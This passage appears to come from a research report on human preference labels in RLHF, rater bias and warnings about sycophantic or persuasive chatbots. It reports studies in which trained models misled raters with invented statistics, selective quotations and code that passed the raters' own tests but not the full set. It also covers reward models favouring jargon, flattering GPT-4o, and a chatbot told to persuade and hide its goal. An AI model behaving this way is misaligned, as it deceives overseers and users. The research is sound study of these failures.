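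The raters were better prepared than most people in such experiments. For the reading task, the researchers hired 45 people through the freelance site Upwork, many of them teachers, writers or editors. After each person had judged ten practice items, the researchers dropped those with very low accuracy, particularly people who agreed blindly with the model, and kept 35. For the programming task, they hired 20 people, mainly computer science or electronic engineering students, and kept ten of them after each had practiced on ten programs.

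Raters earned more for accurate judgements. Readers earned $3 for a correct judgement and $1.50 for a wrong one. Programmers who were certain of a verdict earned $9 if it was right and $1 if it was wrong. Readers had three minutes for each question, while programmers had ten and could write and run their own tests. Neither group knew whether an output came from the model before or after RLHF.

| Task and source of the reward | Change in share of outputs approved | Raters' error rate, before → after | False positive rate, before → after |
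|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgements of similar arguments | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Raters approved more outputs after RLHF, but the outputs were barely more likely to be correct. Raters judging the first reading model's outputs after RLHF were wrong more than half the time. The false positive rates cover only questions that the model got wrong both before and after RLHF, so their increase does not reflect a change in which questions it got wrong.

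Carelessness doesn't explain the result. Readers used the full three minutes both before and after the model was trained, and programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests. Error rates rose for most raters rather than just a gullible few, including 71% and 76% of raters on the two reading comparisons and nine of the ten programmers.

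The raters' written reasons help explain how the training misled them. The original reading model often argued badly for wrong answers, for example by starting with a case for one option and finishing with the other. The trained model argued for the same option throughout and supported it with invented statistics or selective quotations. The trained coding model wrote programs with more tangled logic, which raters found hard to follow, so they ran a few tests of their own instead, and the programs often passed. One program passed all four tests that a rater wrote, and the rater was certain it was correct, but it passed only 26.8% of the full set.

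Because Wen and colleagues compared models rather than ways of preparing raters, their experiment doesn't show how much the practice or the bonuses helped. Raters who had both still approved many more wrong answers. A general warning about persuasive arguments would have cautioned the readers, but it would not have helped the programmers choose which test to run.

The raters are fairly similar to those in a commercial programme, but their conditions may differ. The reading passages averaged about 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words), which would take most people well over three minutes to read, so the raters had to judge many arguments without reading the whole text. Raters with more time might catch more mistakes. The models are also small and old by present standards, and current ones may make fewer mistakes but defend them better.

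### Padding, jargon and flattery in matched pairs

Raters appeared less easily swayed in a 2025 study by Bharadwaj and colleagues, who used GPT-4o to write matched pairs of answers. People chose the longer answer only 33.7% of the time and the one with more jargon only 20.9% of the time. They chose the more sycophantic answer about half the time. The main exception was lists, which people strongly preferred.

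The researchers tested four public reward models on the same pairs. On average, the models chose the longer version 60.1% of the time and the one with more jargon 47.5% of the time. Across all five features, a feature's presence correlated slightly negatively with people's choices (−0.12 on average) and positively with a strong reward model's choices (+0.36). Three commercial language models acting as judges, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, chose the sycophantic version roughly 75–85% of the time.

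These results are compatible with those of Hosking and colleagues, who tested whether raters notice errors. The matched pairs tested only which version people preferred, since neither was meant to contain more errors. Someone who dislikes padding may still believe a confident mistake. The matched pairs also came from an instruction to lengthen an answer and change nothing else, whereas answers in the 2023 study varied naturally in length, and longer ones often say more. Raters in that study preferred longer answers until they became repetitive.

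The result for flattery is less certain. GPT-4o was told not to overdo the flattery in the sycophantic versions, so raters saw only a mild form, and 100 pairs are too few to rule out a modest preference for it.

Working conditions may also have made these raters more careful than usual. They had passed Prolific's assessment for AI tasks, earned the equivalent of $15 an hour and had to justify every choice in writing. Each person judged at most three pairs per feature, so fatigue had little effect. The researchers rated vagueness themselves because it required knowledge of AI research. Company raters who compare hundreds of answers a day without having to explain their choices may not dislike padding as much.

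### Ratings that change from one day to the next

All of these studies treat a label as recording what the rater thought of the answer. Ghafouri and colleagues looked for cases where the same person had rated almost the same thing twice. In PRISM, a dataset of people's scores for chatbot answers, the two scores differed by at least 15 points on a 100-point scale in 136 of 683 such cases. One person gave the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" scores of 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions.

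In 44 of the cases with a large difference, the prompt, answer and model were identical. The researchers judged that 25 of these involved content, such as a greeting, that gave the rater no real basis for an opinion. In 14 others, the rater could reasonably have interpreted the answer in more than one way. For example, one person gave 87 and later 54 to a neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model. That reply might seem balanced on one day and evasive on another.

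Wording had a similar effect in PluriHarms, a dataset in which people rated how harmful prompts were. One rater gave scores of 100 and 0 to two differently worded requests for how to override a nuclear reactor's safety systems. Across three such pairs, 16.7% of raters' paired scores differed by more than 30 points.

Raters with no settled view are likely to rely on whatever stands out, which may be a confident tone or a tidy list. A warning would also stand out, so it could change many of these raters' labels without making the labels more accurate.

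The evidence for this concern is limited because the sample of prompts was small and the researchers classified the inconsistencies themselves. Inattention may explain some of the variation, although they report that it persisted among people who passed attention checks. They also accept that raters probably hold stable preferences when one answer is clearly better. The problem is therefore greater for judgements of tone, harm or political balance than for factual errors, where a warning can steer raters towards a correct answer.

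### How much of the fault is the raters'?

Raters contribute to the problem, but training can turn a weak or even a justified preference into a strong one. For example, in a sample of the data used to train their reward models, Bharadwaj and colleagues found that when only one answer had jargon, people had chosen that answer 54.4% of the time. This may have been sensible, since good answers to technical questions often need technical terms. But the reward models favored needless jargon more than twice as often as people did.

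Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that raters who rightly prefer answers that agree with a correct user may teach the model to agree with users in general. They examined labels but did not train models on them, so this remains a hypothesis. If it is right, even a warning that made raters' judgements perfectly accurate would leave some sycophancy, unless the data also contained enough cases where the user was wrong.

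Small preferences also matter. In the antibiotics example, a 60% preference for agreement was enough to make a model agree far more often, and the crowdworkers' preference for the more agreeable answer was nearly as strong, at 59%. However, the example assumed that raters favoured agreement even when the user was mistaken, and the crowdworkers' preference was much weaker for mistaken moral claims.

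The programming and reading experiments provide the most direct test of the reward's effect. Wen and colleagues repeated the training, rewarding correct outputs instead of approved ones, and had raters judge a random 160 of the original 250 questions. The models became more accurate, and the false positive rate rose far less than before. The misleading behaviour therefore came largely from rewarding approval. But the approval-based rewards were flawed because they were modelled on people's habits, such as checking a program with two easy tests. Better checking by raters would have helped only if it had changed the reward as well as the raters' final verdicts.

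Some sycophancy begins before a model is trained on human preferences. Sharma and colleagues found it in Claude 2 at the start of reinforcement learning, which suggests that it came from earlier training on text and example answers. Some forms then increased during reinforcement learning. But when the researchers used the same reward model to pick the best of up to 32 answers from an earlier model, two of the three forms they measured became less common. The effect of preference labels therefore depends partly on how a developer uses them.

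AI judges can train a model to agree inappropriately without a human rater. Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked Claude Opus to write grading rules for values such as supportiveness and social harmony. The rule for social harmony rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". The researchers trained copies of a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, on rules that promoted 20 such values, and other copies on rules that promoted their opposites. The first group agreed inappropriately in 39.9% of test cases and the second in 36.9%. The gap is small, and the researchers had picked values likely to produce one.

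In a separate test of 14 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.6 Opus, placing a short profile of the user before the question raised inappropriate agreement by an average of seven percentage points, without any further training. Changing raters' instructions would not remove this effect, because it appears when the model reads about its user, but better labels might make a model less sensitive to it.

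In *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), its first statement about the GPT-4o update it withdrew, OpenAI wrote that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. A thumbs-up records only whether a user liked an answer at that moment, so it can't show whether the advice later turned out well.

According to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, the testers who sensed a problem before the release were told to focus on tone and style, and their instructions did not explicitly mention sycophancy. A flattering model can do well on both tone and style.

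## Why knowing about a bias often fails to remove it

With instructions that mentioned sycophancy, those testers would have known what to look for, but their own judgement might still have been biased, because people who know about a bias often still show it. Many assume it affects only others. Those who accept that it affects them seldom know how much, so they can't tell how far to adjust. The experiments behind these findings mostly used students and online volunteers making simple judgements, and none involved rating AI answers.

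### The bias blind spot

*The Bias Blind Spot* (Pronin, Lin and Ross, 2002) gave a name to people's tendency to see bias more readily in others' judgement than in their own. The researchers asked 24 Stanford students to read short, neutrally worded descriptions of eight biases, such as taking credit for success while blaming failure on circumstances. On a scale from 1 to 9, the students rated their own susceptibility at 5.31 and the average American's at 6.75. When a second class compared themselves with their classmates, the gap was smaller but still present (5.05 against 5.85).

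The second class thought they were at least as prone as their classmates to procrastination, fear of public speaking and underestimating how long a task will take. People find out about these failings, for example when they miss a deadline, but a rater who scores a flattering answer too high usually doesn't find out about the mistake.

Another of the experiments came closer to a warning. Ninety-one students rated themselves against other Stanford students on six traits, including dependability and selfishness, and 79 rated themselves better than average. They then read that 70–80% of people do this. The researchers asked how the most accurate and objective measures available would rate them. Of the 79, only 24% thought they had rated themselves too generously, while 63% stood by their ratings and 13% said they had been too modest.

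Sixty of the 91 students stood by a claim to be better than average. Some of them were no doubt right, since about half of any group is better than its median member, but 60 is too many for all of them to be right if the group was typical of Stanford. The experiment measured whether students admitted to a bias. They did not rate themselves again, so it can't show whether the description would have made a second rating more accurate.

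Pronin and colleagues also tested whether people notice a bias in a partner that they miss in themselves. Pairs of students took a sham test of social intelligence. The experimenter told one student in each pair, chosen at random, that they had done well and the other that they had done badly. In 15 of the 20 pairs, the high scorer thought the test more valid than the low scorer did. All the students then read about this tendency and looked at both sets of opinions. On a scale from 1 to 7, members of those 15 pairs rated the score's influence at an average of 4.30 on their partner's opinions and 3.57 on their own. Most of this gap came from the high scorers, while the low scorers judged themselves and their partners about equally biased.

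*Bias Blind Spot* (Scopelliti, Morewedge and colleagues, 2015) introduced a 14-item scale to measure the blind spot. People rate how prone they and the average American are to each bias, from 1 to 7, and their blind spot is how much higher they rate the average American, averaged across the items. The researchers gave the scale to 661 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. These workers resemble paid raters more closely than Stanford students do. The average blind spot was 1.48 points. About 85% of the workers had one, and only one person clearly rated themselves as more biased than the average American.

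People with a large blind spot also gave less weight to advice. In another experiment, people guessed the weight of household objects, saw someone else's guess and could then revise their own. Those with a large blind spot moved 16% of the way towards the other guess, compared with 22% for those with a small one. The difference is modest, but it suggests that some raters will also discount corrections from a senior reviewer.

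### Why people exempt themselves

In *Valuing thoughts, ignoring behavior* (2007), Pronin and Kugler traced the blind spot to trust in introspection. People relied more on their own thoughts and motives to judge whether they were biased, and more on how people generally behave to judge whether others were. But people cannot detect many biases by introspection. Pronin, Gilovich and Ross (2004) add in *Objectivity in the Eye of the Beholder* that people who look inward usually feel reassured, because they find sound reasons for their judgement.

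*The Introspection Illusion* (Pronin, 2009) describes a study by Nisbett and Wilson in which students watched an interview with a university instructor who had an unfamiliar foreign accent. Some saw him give warm answers and others saw him give cold ones. Those who saw the warm version found his accent more pleasant, an example of the halo effect. The students did not notice that his manner had affected their view of the accent, and even claimed the reverse, that the accent had made them like or dislike him. Similarly, a rater who prefers an answer because it is flattering may sincerely say that it was clearer. Asking raters to search their reasoning for bias may therefore make them more confident without making them more accurate.

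The blind spot may also result partly from how psychologists ask about it. In *Hypothesized drivers of the bias blind spot*, Mandel, Collins and colleagues (2022) point out that participants first read that people show some tendency and then rate how strongly the average person shows it. Participants give the average person a high rating because they have just read that people in general are biased, but the statement doesn't tell them how biased they themselves are. If this is right, ratings of other people should cluster above the middle of the scale, while ratings of oneself should vary more. Mandel and colleagues tested this explanation and two others in two experiments with 1,057 people and found the most support for this one, though they think the blind spot probably has several causes.

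Which explanation is right makes little difference to someone writing a warning. Raters can believe that "raters tend to favour flattering answers" without applying it to their own work, because it describes people in general.

Hiring cleverer raters is unlikely to solve the problem. Mandel and colleagues describe a 2012 study by West and others in which people who did better on reasoning tests had slightly larger blind spots, although the size of the blind spot was generally unrelated to how biased people were on actual tasks. Scopelliti and colleagues found only weak correlations, in different directions. For example, blind spot size had a correlation of −0.13 with mathematics scores on a university entrance test and −0.23 with a test of resisting tempting wrong answers, but +0.16 with enjoyment of thinking. Professional experience doesn't guarantee that people will recognise their own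 bias either. Mandel and colleagues cite research in which forensic experts saw bias as a problem among their colleagues but found much less of it in their own judgements.

### What a rater needs in order to correct a bias

Wilson and Brekke (1994) set out the conditions for removing an unwanted influence from a judgement, and *A New Look at Anchoring Effects* (Wilson, Houston and colleagues, 1996) restates them. People must be aware of the bias, want to correct it, know its direction and size, and have enough control over their response to adjust it. If any of these conditions is not met, the judgement can remain biased.

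Suppose the answer that accepts the claim about antibiotics and colds also praises the user for asking a perceptive question, and a rater has to score its accuracy from 1 to 7. The rater will probably notice the praise, particularly after a warning. The rater will find it much harder to notice that the praise has raised the score, because they experience only an impression that the answer is good.

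The rater must also see the influence as unwanted. A rater whose guide rewards warmth may feel that a warm answer deserves the extra point.

Raters also need to know which way to correct. Flattery pleases some readers and irritates others, so one rater may need to lower a score and another to raise it. The raters in the matched-pair study by Bharadwaj and colleagues chose the longer answer only about a third of the time. Warning them that people favour long answers would have meant telling them to correct for a preference they did not have.

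The size of a bias is even harder to judge. A rater inclined to give a flattering answer a 6 can't tell by introspection whether they would have given it a 5 or a 2 without the praise. Comparing two answers doesn't avoid this problem. A rater who leans towards the flattering answer must decide whether the praise accounts for all of that preference, because a smaller correction wouldn't change the choice.

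Finally, the rater must be able to correct the score. A rater who doesn't know the relevant medical fact can lower the score but won't know how low it should be.

### Warnings about halo, hindsight and anchoring

Wetzel, Wilson and Kort's 1981 paper, *The Halo Effect Revisited: Forewarned Is Not Forearmed*, reported that warning people about the halo effect did not protect them from it. Fischhoff had found in 1977 that telling people about hindsight bias did not get rid of it either. Hindsight bias is people's tendency to overestimate how much they would have known before they learned the answer.

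In *The effects of mental contamination on the hindsight bias*, Marks and Arkes (2010) ran eight experiments on people told to disregard information, and concluded that their success in doing so depends on whether they confuse where it came from. A rater may read a confident claim in an answer and later mistake it for something they already knew. A warning to ignore the confident tone would then come too late, because the rater would no longer connect the belief with the answer.

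Wilson and colleagues tested the most thorough set of warnings, in an experiment on anchoring, which is the tendency of a number, even an irrelevant one, to pull later estimates toward it. They gave psychology students an ID number to copy down, asked whether it was higher or lower than the number of doctors in the local phone book, and then asked them to estimate the number of doctors. A control group saw no ID number. The 408 students all knew little about the true figure.

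The researchers also warned seven groups that a number in someone's head can affect their later answers, and asked them not to let this happen. They varied what they told participants about the direction of the effect and whether the warning came before the ID number, after it, or after the comparison. One group read the warning only after giving an estimate, and could then change their answer.

| Group | Average estimate of the number of doctors |
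|---|---|
| No ID number | 219 |
| Warned correctly that large numbers raise estimates (three groups) | 487, 501 and 539 |
| Warned wrongly that large numbers lower estimates | 641 |
| Not yet warned, before revising the estimate | 745 |

Every group that saw the ID number, whatever its warning, gave significantly higher estimates than the control group. The warnings did have some effect, since students who could revise their estimates lowered them, though not by enough. Students who had been misled about the direction of the bias gave higher estimates than those with correct information, which suggests that people adjusted in whatever direction they thought was needed. Wilson and colleagues think it unlikely that the students were just trying to please the experimenters, because the answers were anonymous.

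The experiment is better evidence that warnings did not eliminate anchoring than that they had no effect. The groups that saw the number did not differ significantly in pairwise tests, but each had only about 45 students and their guesses varied widely, so a warning that reduced anchoring by a quarter could easily have gone undetected.

The students' own reports show the blind spot. On a scale where 5 meant no effect, they rated the ID number's influence at 5.23 on themselves and 5.53 on other people. Which warning they received changed their ratings for others but not for themselves. Those who reported no influence still gave an average estimate of 365, two-thirds higher than the control group's. The wording of the question may explain why people rate others as more biased, but it can't explain why people who denied any influence gave higher estimates than the control group.

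Wanting to be accurate did not help either. In a smaller experiment, Wilson and colleagues offered a restaurant dinner for two to the student with the most accurate answer. They told some students that the prize depended on the question about doctors and others that it depended on a later question. The ID number influenced both groups about equally, but those competing on the doctors question believed that it had affected them less than it had affected other people.

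Judging an answer differs from estimating an unknown number because a rater can reread the text, look up a claim, or cross out the praise and judge what remains. But raters who rely on a general impression, as many must when time is short, are in much the same position as the students. They know that something irrelevant may have influenced them, but they cannot measure how much.

### How people come to overcorrect

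People who try to remove a bias can also overcorrect. Econlib's *Overcoming Bias* (2010) quotes Wilson and Brekke's review of attempts to make people aware of biases. Awareness removed the bias in some studies, but in others people adjusted too little, too much, or not at all. In priming experiments, people usually judge a stranger to be kinder if something has recently reminded them of kindness. When they realise that the idea came to mind for an arbitrary reason, they often judge the stranger to be less kind than they would have without the reminder.

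Information that comes easily to mind can pull a judgement towards it or push it away, and Strack, Schwarz and colleagues (1993) describe both patterns in this research. Earlier psychologists had tended to treat the pull as natural and the push as the result of trying to correct for it. Petty and Wegener (1993), in *Flexible Correction Processes in Social Judgment*, questioned whether the pull always comes first. In their account, correction can go in either direction, because people adjust according to their own theory of how something has influenced them. They correct too little if they underestimate the influence and too much if they overestimate it. If they are wrong about its direction, the correction adds to the bias.

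A warning gives every rater the same theory of their bias, although raters are not equally biased. The formula from the discussion of measurement shows a possible effect. Suppose that half of a programme's raters have no bias towards answers that agree with the user (β = 0) and half have a strong one (β = 2.8), so the average is 1.4. Suppose also that a warning leads every rater to correct by 1.4. As before, the better answer is better by one unit, and the user is right half the time.

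| Raters | Correct choices before the warning | Correct choices after the warning |
|---|---|---|
| No bias | 73% | 66% |
| Strong bias | 56% | 66% |
| All raters | 65% | 66% |

Biased raters improve, but unbiased raters get worse by nearly as much, so average accuracy rises by little more than one point. This happens even though the correction is exactly the right size for the average rater. A manager who looked only at how often raters chose the answer that agreed with the user would see that rate fall from 71% to 50%. Since users are right half the time, the bias would seem to be gone.

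In *Reducing Discrimination*, Axt and Lai distinguish between reducing the number of errors people make and reducing how much those errors favour one side. In the example, the warning balances the errors but barely reduces their number.

Research on the bias blind spot gives little reason to expect that the raters who most need to correct will correct the most, because people's beliefs about how biased they are have little connection with how biased they actually are. A conscientious rater who was never swayed by flattery may take the warning seriously, while one who was swayed may assume it refers to someone else.

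### When knowledge does help

Knowing about a bias can still help. Some of the studies Wilson and Brekke reviewed found that awareness removed a bias altogether, and even the anchoring experiment found some adjustment in the right direction. The strongest argument for warnings is that a bias can shrink when people know its direction and have a standard to correct towards.

Another anchoring experiment shows the value of having a standard to judge against. Wilson and colleagues had some of 116 students draw the number 1,930 from a bag, then asked all of them how many countries belonged to the United Nations. The number influenced students who knew little about the subject, but not those who considered themselves knowledgeable. Wilson and colleagues suggest that the knowledgeable students could recall what they believed to be the answer, so they didn't need the number as a starting point and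 didn't have to work out how much it had affected them. Similarly, a rater who knows that antibiotics don't act on viruses can judge the flattering answer against that knowledge.

Scopelliti and colleagues provide evidence that a written explanation can reduce the fundamental attribution error, the tendency to explain what people do by their character and overlook their circumstances. They randomly assigned 297 Mechanical Turk workers to read either an article on the error or an unrelated article of the same length. The article on the error described it, gave examples and explained how to correct for it. Everyone then answered nine questions designed to reveal the error. The researchers' estimates imply that those who had read about it made it about 30% less often.

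The article went well beyond a typical warning by telling readers which way they were likely to err and what they were overlooking. They could therefore consider the circumstances without first estimating how biased they were. But everyone took the test straight after reading, so the experiment can't show how long the benefit lasted. It also can't show whether some readers began to blame circumstances too much, because the score counted errors in only one direction.

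Scopelliti and colleagues also found that the article had no significant effect on people with the largest blind spots, those who scored above 2.55 on the scale. They conclude that a large blind spot makes people resist training, but their estimates would also fit if these people gained less because they had less to correct. Among people who read the unrelated article, those with larger blind spots made fewer errors. Among people who read about the error, the expected number of errors was about 3.5 out of nine, whatever the size of their blind spot. A programme would therefore be unwise to use the scale to decide which raters cannot be trained, especially since training can reduce the blind spot.

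### What a useful warning would contain

A warning such as "Beware of flattering answers" only partly meets Wilson and Brekke's conditions for correcting a bias. It makes raters aware of an influence and hints at its direction, but it does not give them a reason to think that they are affected, indicate how large the effect is, or show them what an unbiased rating would be.

Evidence from the raters' own programme would address the first of these gaps better than a general statement about human nature. Each rater could see a few gold items that they got wrong, with an explanation of each mistake. This would also give them some of the feedback that people get about procrastination but rarely get about bias. A personal bias score would be less useful because, as the earlier calculations showed, a short test measures one person too imprecisely.

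Giving raters the size of the average bias could do harm, since it would invite all of them to subtract the same amount. It is safer to give them a way of judging accuracy that does not depend on knowing how biased they are. For the antibiotics example, a warning based on hypothetical results might read:

> In last month's checks, our raters approved 60% of wrong answers that agreed with the user and 40% of those that contradicted the user. The attached examples include some you approved. Many answers that agree with the user are right, so do not mark an answer down for agreeing. Before you mark an answer for accuracy, look up the main claim it shares with the user.

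Raters learn from the figures the direction of the bias and that it occurs among people doing their job. The third sentence is meant to prevent overcorrection. The last sentence gives raters a fact they can find and use as a standard. It is closer to a procedure than to a warning, as is the better-known advice to consider the opposite. Following it takes time, so it will work only if the programme allows raters to look things up.

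No experiment described here tested this kind of warning on raters, so a programme would still need to run a trial. It would also need gold items before writing the warning, to supply the warning's figures. If those items showed that its raters already preferred plain answers, a warning about flattery would be more likely to create a bias than to remove one.

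## Experiments that warned people about flattering or persuasive AI

In 2026 several research teams tested warnings on people chatting with an AI system. Warning people that a chatbot might flatter them lowered their opinion of it but had no clear effect on their beliefs. Warning people that a chatbot might be trying to persuade them cut its influence on their political views by about half. These experiments are only indirect evidence about raters, because the participants were ordinary people from online research panels who reported their own beliefs, whereas a rater marks the quality of an answer.

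### A banner above a flattering chatbot

Legislators have proposed warning labels for chatbots, particularly to protect minors. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested three labels on 2,610 people recruited through Prolific. Each participant had eight exchanges with a version of GPT-4o about a personal dispute they had been through, such as leaving someone out or interfering in someone else's business. The researchers had instructed the model to treat the user's behaviour as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable".

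Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, had already used this kind of chat to compare a flattering model with one that did not flatter. People who talked to the flattering model trusted it more and were less willing to repair the conflict. In the warning experiment everyone met the flattering model, and only the banner above the chat differed between the four groups:

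- no banner
- a notice that the chatbot was AI and not human
- a notice that the chatbot was AI, with the warning "It may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong"
- the same notice and warning, plus a statement that this harms people's relationships and well-being.

Participants then rated the chatbot and also rated, from 1 to 7, whether their own behaviour had been right or wrong and how far they agreed that they should apologise, make things better or change something about themselves. The notice that the chatbot was AI made no detectable difference to any of these ratings. The table compares the two warnings about flattery with no banner, using Cohen's d, the difference between two groups' averages in standard deviations. Brackets show 95% intervals for the participants' own beliefs and intentions.

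| Rating | Warning about flattery | Warning about flattery and its harms |
|---|---|---|
| Moral trust in the chatbot | −0.18 | −0.16 |
| Trust in its performance | −0.11 | −0.11 |
| Its objectivity | −0.11 | −0.11 |
| Likelihood of using it again | −0.15 | −0.11 |
| Quality of its responses | no significant change | −0.14 |
| Feeling understood and cared for | no significant change | no significant change |
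| Belief that the user was in the right | −0.08 (−0.19 to 0.03) | −0.09 (−0.20 to 0.02) |
| Willingness to repair the conflict | 0.06 (−0.05 to 0.17) | −0.01 (−0.12 to 0.09) |

All of these effects are small. If the difference is 0.15, a randomly chosen warned participant would give a lower rating than a randomly chosen unwarned one about 54% of the time, compared with 50% if the warning had no effect.

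### What the null result leaves open

Before collecting data, Ibrahim and colleagues set 0.15 as the smallest benefit worth detecting. They would conclude that a warning had no meaningful benefit only if its 95% interval ruled out a benefit of that size. Only the longer warning's effect on willingness to repair the conflict, which was at most 0.09, met this standard. The shorter warning could have helped willingness to repair by up to 0.17. For users' belief that they were in the right, the intervals include benefits of up to 0.19 and 0.20. The title's claim that labels do not shift the AI's influence is therefore stronger than the data support.

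The researchers describe a gap between how users perceive the AI and how much it influences them. The gap is fairly clear for willingness to repair but not for belief in being right. The longer warning lowered perceived objectivity by 0.11 (statistically significant) and belief in being right by 0.09 (not significant), but the two effects differ by far less than the margin of error on either. Combining the two warnings, and assuming about 650 people in each group, gives an average effect on belief in being right of about −0.085, with an interval from roughly −0.18 to 0.01. This result is compatible with no effect but fits a small benefit better.

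Whether a small benefit would be worth having depends on how much the flattery inflated people's belief. This experiment couldn't measure that because it had no group that talked to an unflattering model. A benefit of 0.20 standard deviations would remove half of the harm if flattery raises the belief by 0.4, but the warnings removed at most a quarter of the harm if flattery raises it by 0.8.

A larger drop would not necessarily have meant better judgement either. The disputes were ambiguous, and some participants had presumably behaved well, but a warning that made those people doubt themselves would still have counted as a success.

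According to Ibrahim and colleagues, Marvel and Ju's *Inoculating citizens against sycophancy in large language models* (2026) similarly showed that warning labels did not reduce the overconfidence that sycophantic AI produces in political discussions.

### Warnings about an attempt to persuade

Psychologists have reason to expect more from warnings about persuasion. Friestad and Wright's persuasion knowledge model (1994) describes how people use what they know about persuaders' motives and tactics to cope with persuasion. Someone who recognises a sales pitch, for example, may start to look for what the seller has left out. Wood and Quinn's *Forewarned and forearmed?* (2003), which reports two meta-analyses of earlier experiments, supports the idea that people resist an appeal more when they know it is coming. Those experiments predate chatbots, which can answer a user's objections one by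 one.

Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, applied this idea to chatbots in two experiments with 3,208 Americans. Before talking with a chatbot, some participants read a short general warning that language models can sound confident without being accurate or balanced, can have motives other than giving accurate information, and may emphasise one side of an issue. The warning included the sentence "They can be 'prompted' to persuade or manipulate."

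In the first experiment, 1,992 people discussed housing policy with GPT-4.1, which used either facts or emotional appeals. The researchers measured participants' views with four questions on a scale from 0 to 100 and by asking which of two charities should receive a $100 donation. The warning reduced the chatbot's effect by 1.8 points on the combined scale. In the second experiment, 1,216 people discussed one of 15 political questions, such as whether to raise the minimum wage, with Grok 4.5. The general warning reduced the shift in views by 3.2 points. A third group also learned which side the chatbot was instructed to argue for, and the reduction in that group was almost the same, at 3.5 points.

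Orchinik and Rand combined the experiments and estimated that warnings cut persuasion by 48%, with an interval from 37% to 60%. Without a warning, views moved an average of 8.4 points in the direction the chatbot argued. The combined estimate of the reduction in points was 2.1, or about a quarter of 8.4. This is a smaller share than 48% because the researchers calculated a percentage for each topic before averaging, and each average weighted the topics and experiments differently. The 48% is therefore a typical proportional reduction, and multiplying it by the average shift doesn't give the average reduction in points.

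The percentage may also be slightly too high. The second experiment divided its participants among 15 topics and three groups, so each group averaged only 27 people per topic. If a control group happened to shift more than usual, the warning looked more effective on that topic, and the larger shift also made that topic's percentage look more precise, which gave it more weight. The estimate in points avoids this problem, and its interval, from 0.7 to 3.4, still excludes zero.

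However, the figures may understate the share of real persuasion that the warning removed. The chatbot argued against the participant's initial view unless that view was near the middle of the scale. People who give an extreme answer tend to give a milder one when they answer again, so part of the 8.4-point shift may have had nothing to do with the chatbot, and a warning couldn't have prevented that part. Orchinik and Rand acknowledge that the shift is not a clean estimate of persuasion. The difference between warned and unwarned people does not have this problem, because the researchers assigned the warning at random.

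Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, found a reduction of similar size, and their experiment shows more clearly which information mattered. They had 1,500 British adults talk to a chatbot that argued for one of 60 policies. One group saw no notice. Another saw a prominent "AI-generated" label, in the European Union's design, before and during the chat. The third group saw the same label and the chatbot's actual instructions, which gave the position it would argue for, its method of persuasion and an order to conceal its goal.

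Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points out of 100 with no notice, 13.1 with the label alone and 6.3 with the instructions. Of the people who saw the label, 97.8% remembered it afterwards, so it did not fail because they overlooked it. But at least 98% of participants in every group, including the group without a label, already knew they were talking to an AI, so they learned almost nothing from it. The same explanation fits Ibrahim and colleagues' notice that the chatbot was AI.

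People who read the instructions were more aware that someone had tried to persuade them, and they reported arguing back more. They also rated the chatbot as colder and more manipulative. They stayed engaged in the conversation, writing slightly more messages than people who saw no notice. Unlike in the experiment on personal conflicts, the warning clearly reduced the chatbot's influence as well as changing people's opinion of it.

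### Why the results differ

The experiments differ in several ways at once, which makes it hard to tell why some warnings worked and others did not.

| Message to users | What the chatbot did | Subject | Mentions a motive? | Less influence? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ibrahim and colleagues, both flattery warnings | Agreed with the user | The user's own conflict | No | Not detectably |
| Orchinik and Rand, both warnings | Argued against most users' views | Politics | Yes | Yes |
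| Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, AI label | Argued for a policy | Politics | No | No |
| Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, label and instructions | Argued for a policy | Politics | Yes | Yes |

The most directly supported explanation is that a warning works when it reveals an intention to influence the user. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr changed only the information about the chatbot's purpose and methods, and the chatbot's influence halved. The flattery warnings described a habit of agreeing with people but gave no reason for it. Ibrahim and colleagues had instructed their chatbot to take the user's side, but none of the banners revealed this.

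The flattery warnings were also vague about how often the chatbot agreed with people who were wrong. This matters even for a perfectly rational user. Suppose a user is 50% sure of being in the right, and an honest adviser would agree 80% of the time if the user was right and 20% of the time if the user was wrong. If the honest adviser agrees, the user should become 80% sure. If there is an even chance that the adviser is one who agrees with everyone, the user should still become 60% sure. The user should stay at 50% only if they know that the adviser always agrees. The warning "It may agree with and validate you" doesn't specify how often the chatbot does this, so a rational user would still treat its agreement as some evidence of being right.

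Theoretical work supports this point. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) mathematically models a perfectly rational person talking to a sycophantic chatbot. According to an essay on the model, *The AI Remembers You But the Governance Audit Doesn't*, this person can spiral into false beliefs even when they know the chatbot might be sycophantic and see only true information. A chatbot can mislead with true statements by choosing ones that support what the user already believes.

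The general warning in Orchinik and Rand's second experiment complicates this account because it was also vague. It mentioned only that someone could instruct a language model to persuade, yet it reduced the chatbot's influence about as much as the warning that revealed the actual instruction. A hint of a motive may be enough to make people wary. But the interval for each warning was nearly seven points wide, so the experiment could easily have missed a real difference between them.

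Flattery may also be harder to resist than argument, whatever the warning mentions. An argument gives people something to dispute, and when Rauchfleisch and Jungherr revealed the chatbot's instructions, people reported disputing its argument more. The researchers measured this after the change in attitudes, so they can't be sure that arguing back caused the resistance. A flattered user has nothing to dispute, because they already accept the chatbot's conclusion. A warning label also doesn't supply the other person's side of a conflict, which a flattering chatbot may leave out. In the 2025 preprint of Cheng and colleagues' study, an exploratory analysis found that the flattering model was less likely than the unflattering one to mention the other person or consider their perspective.

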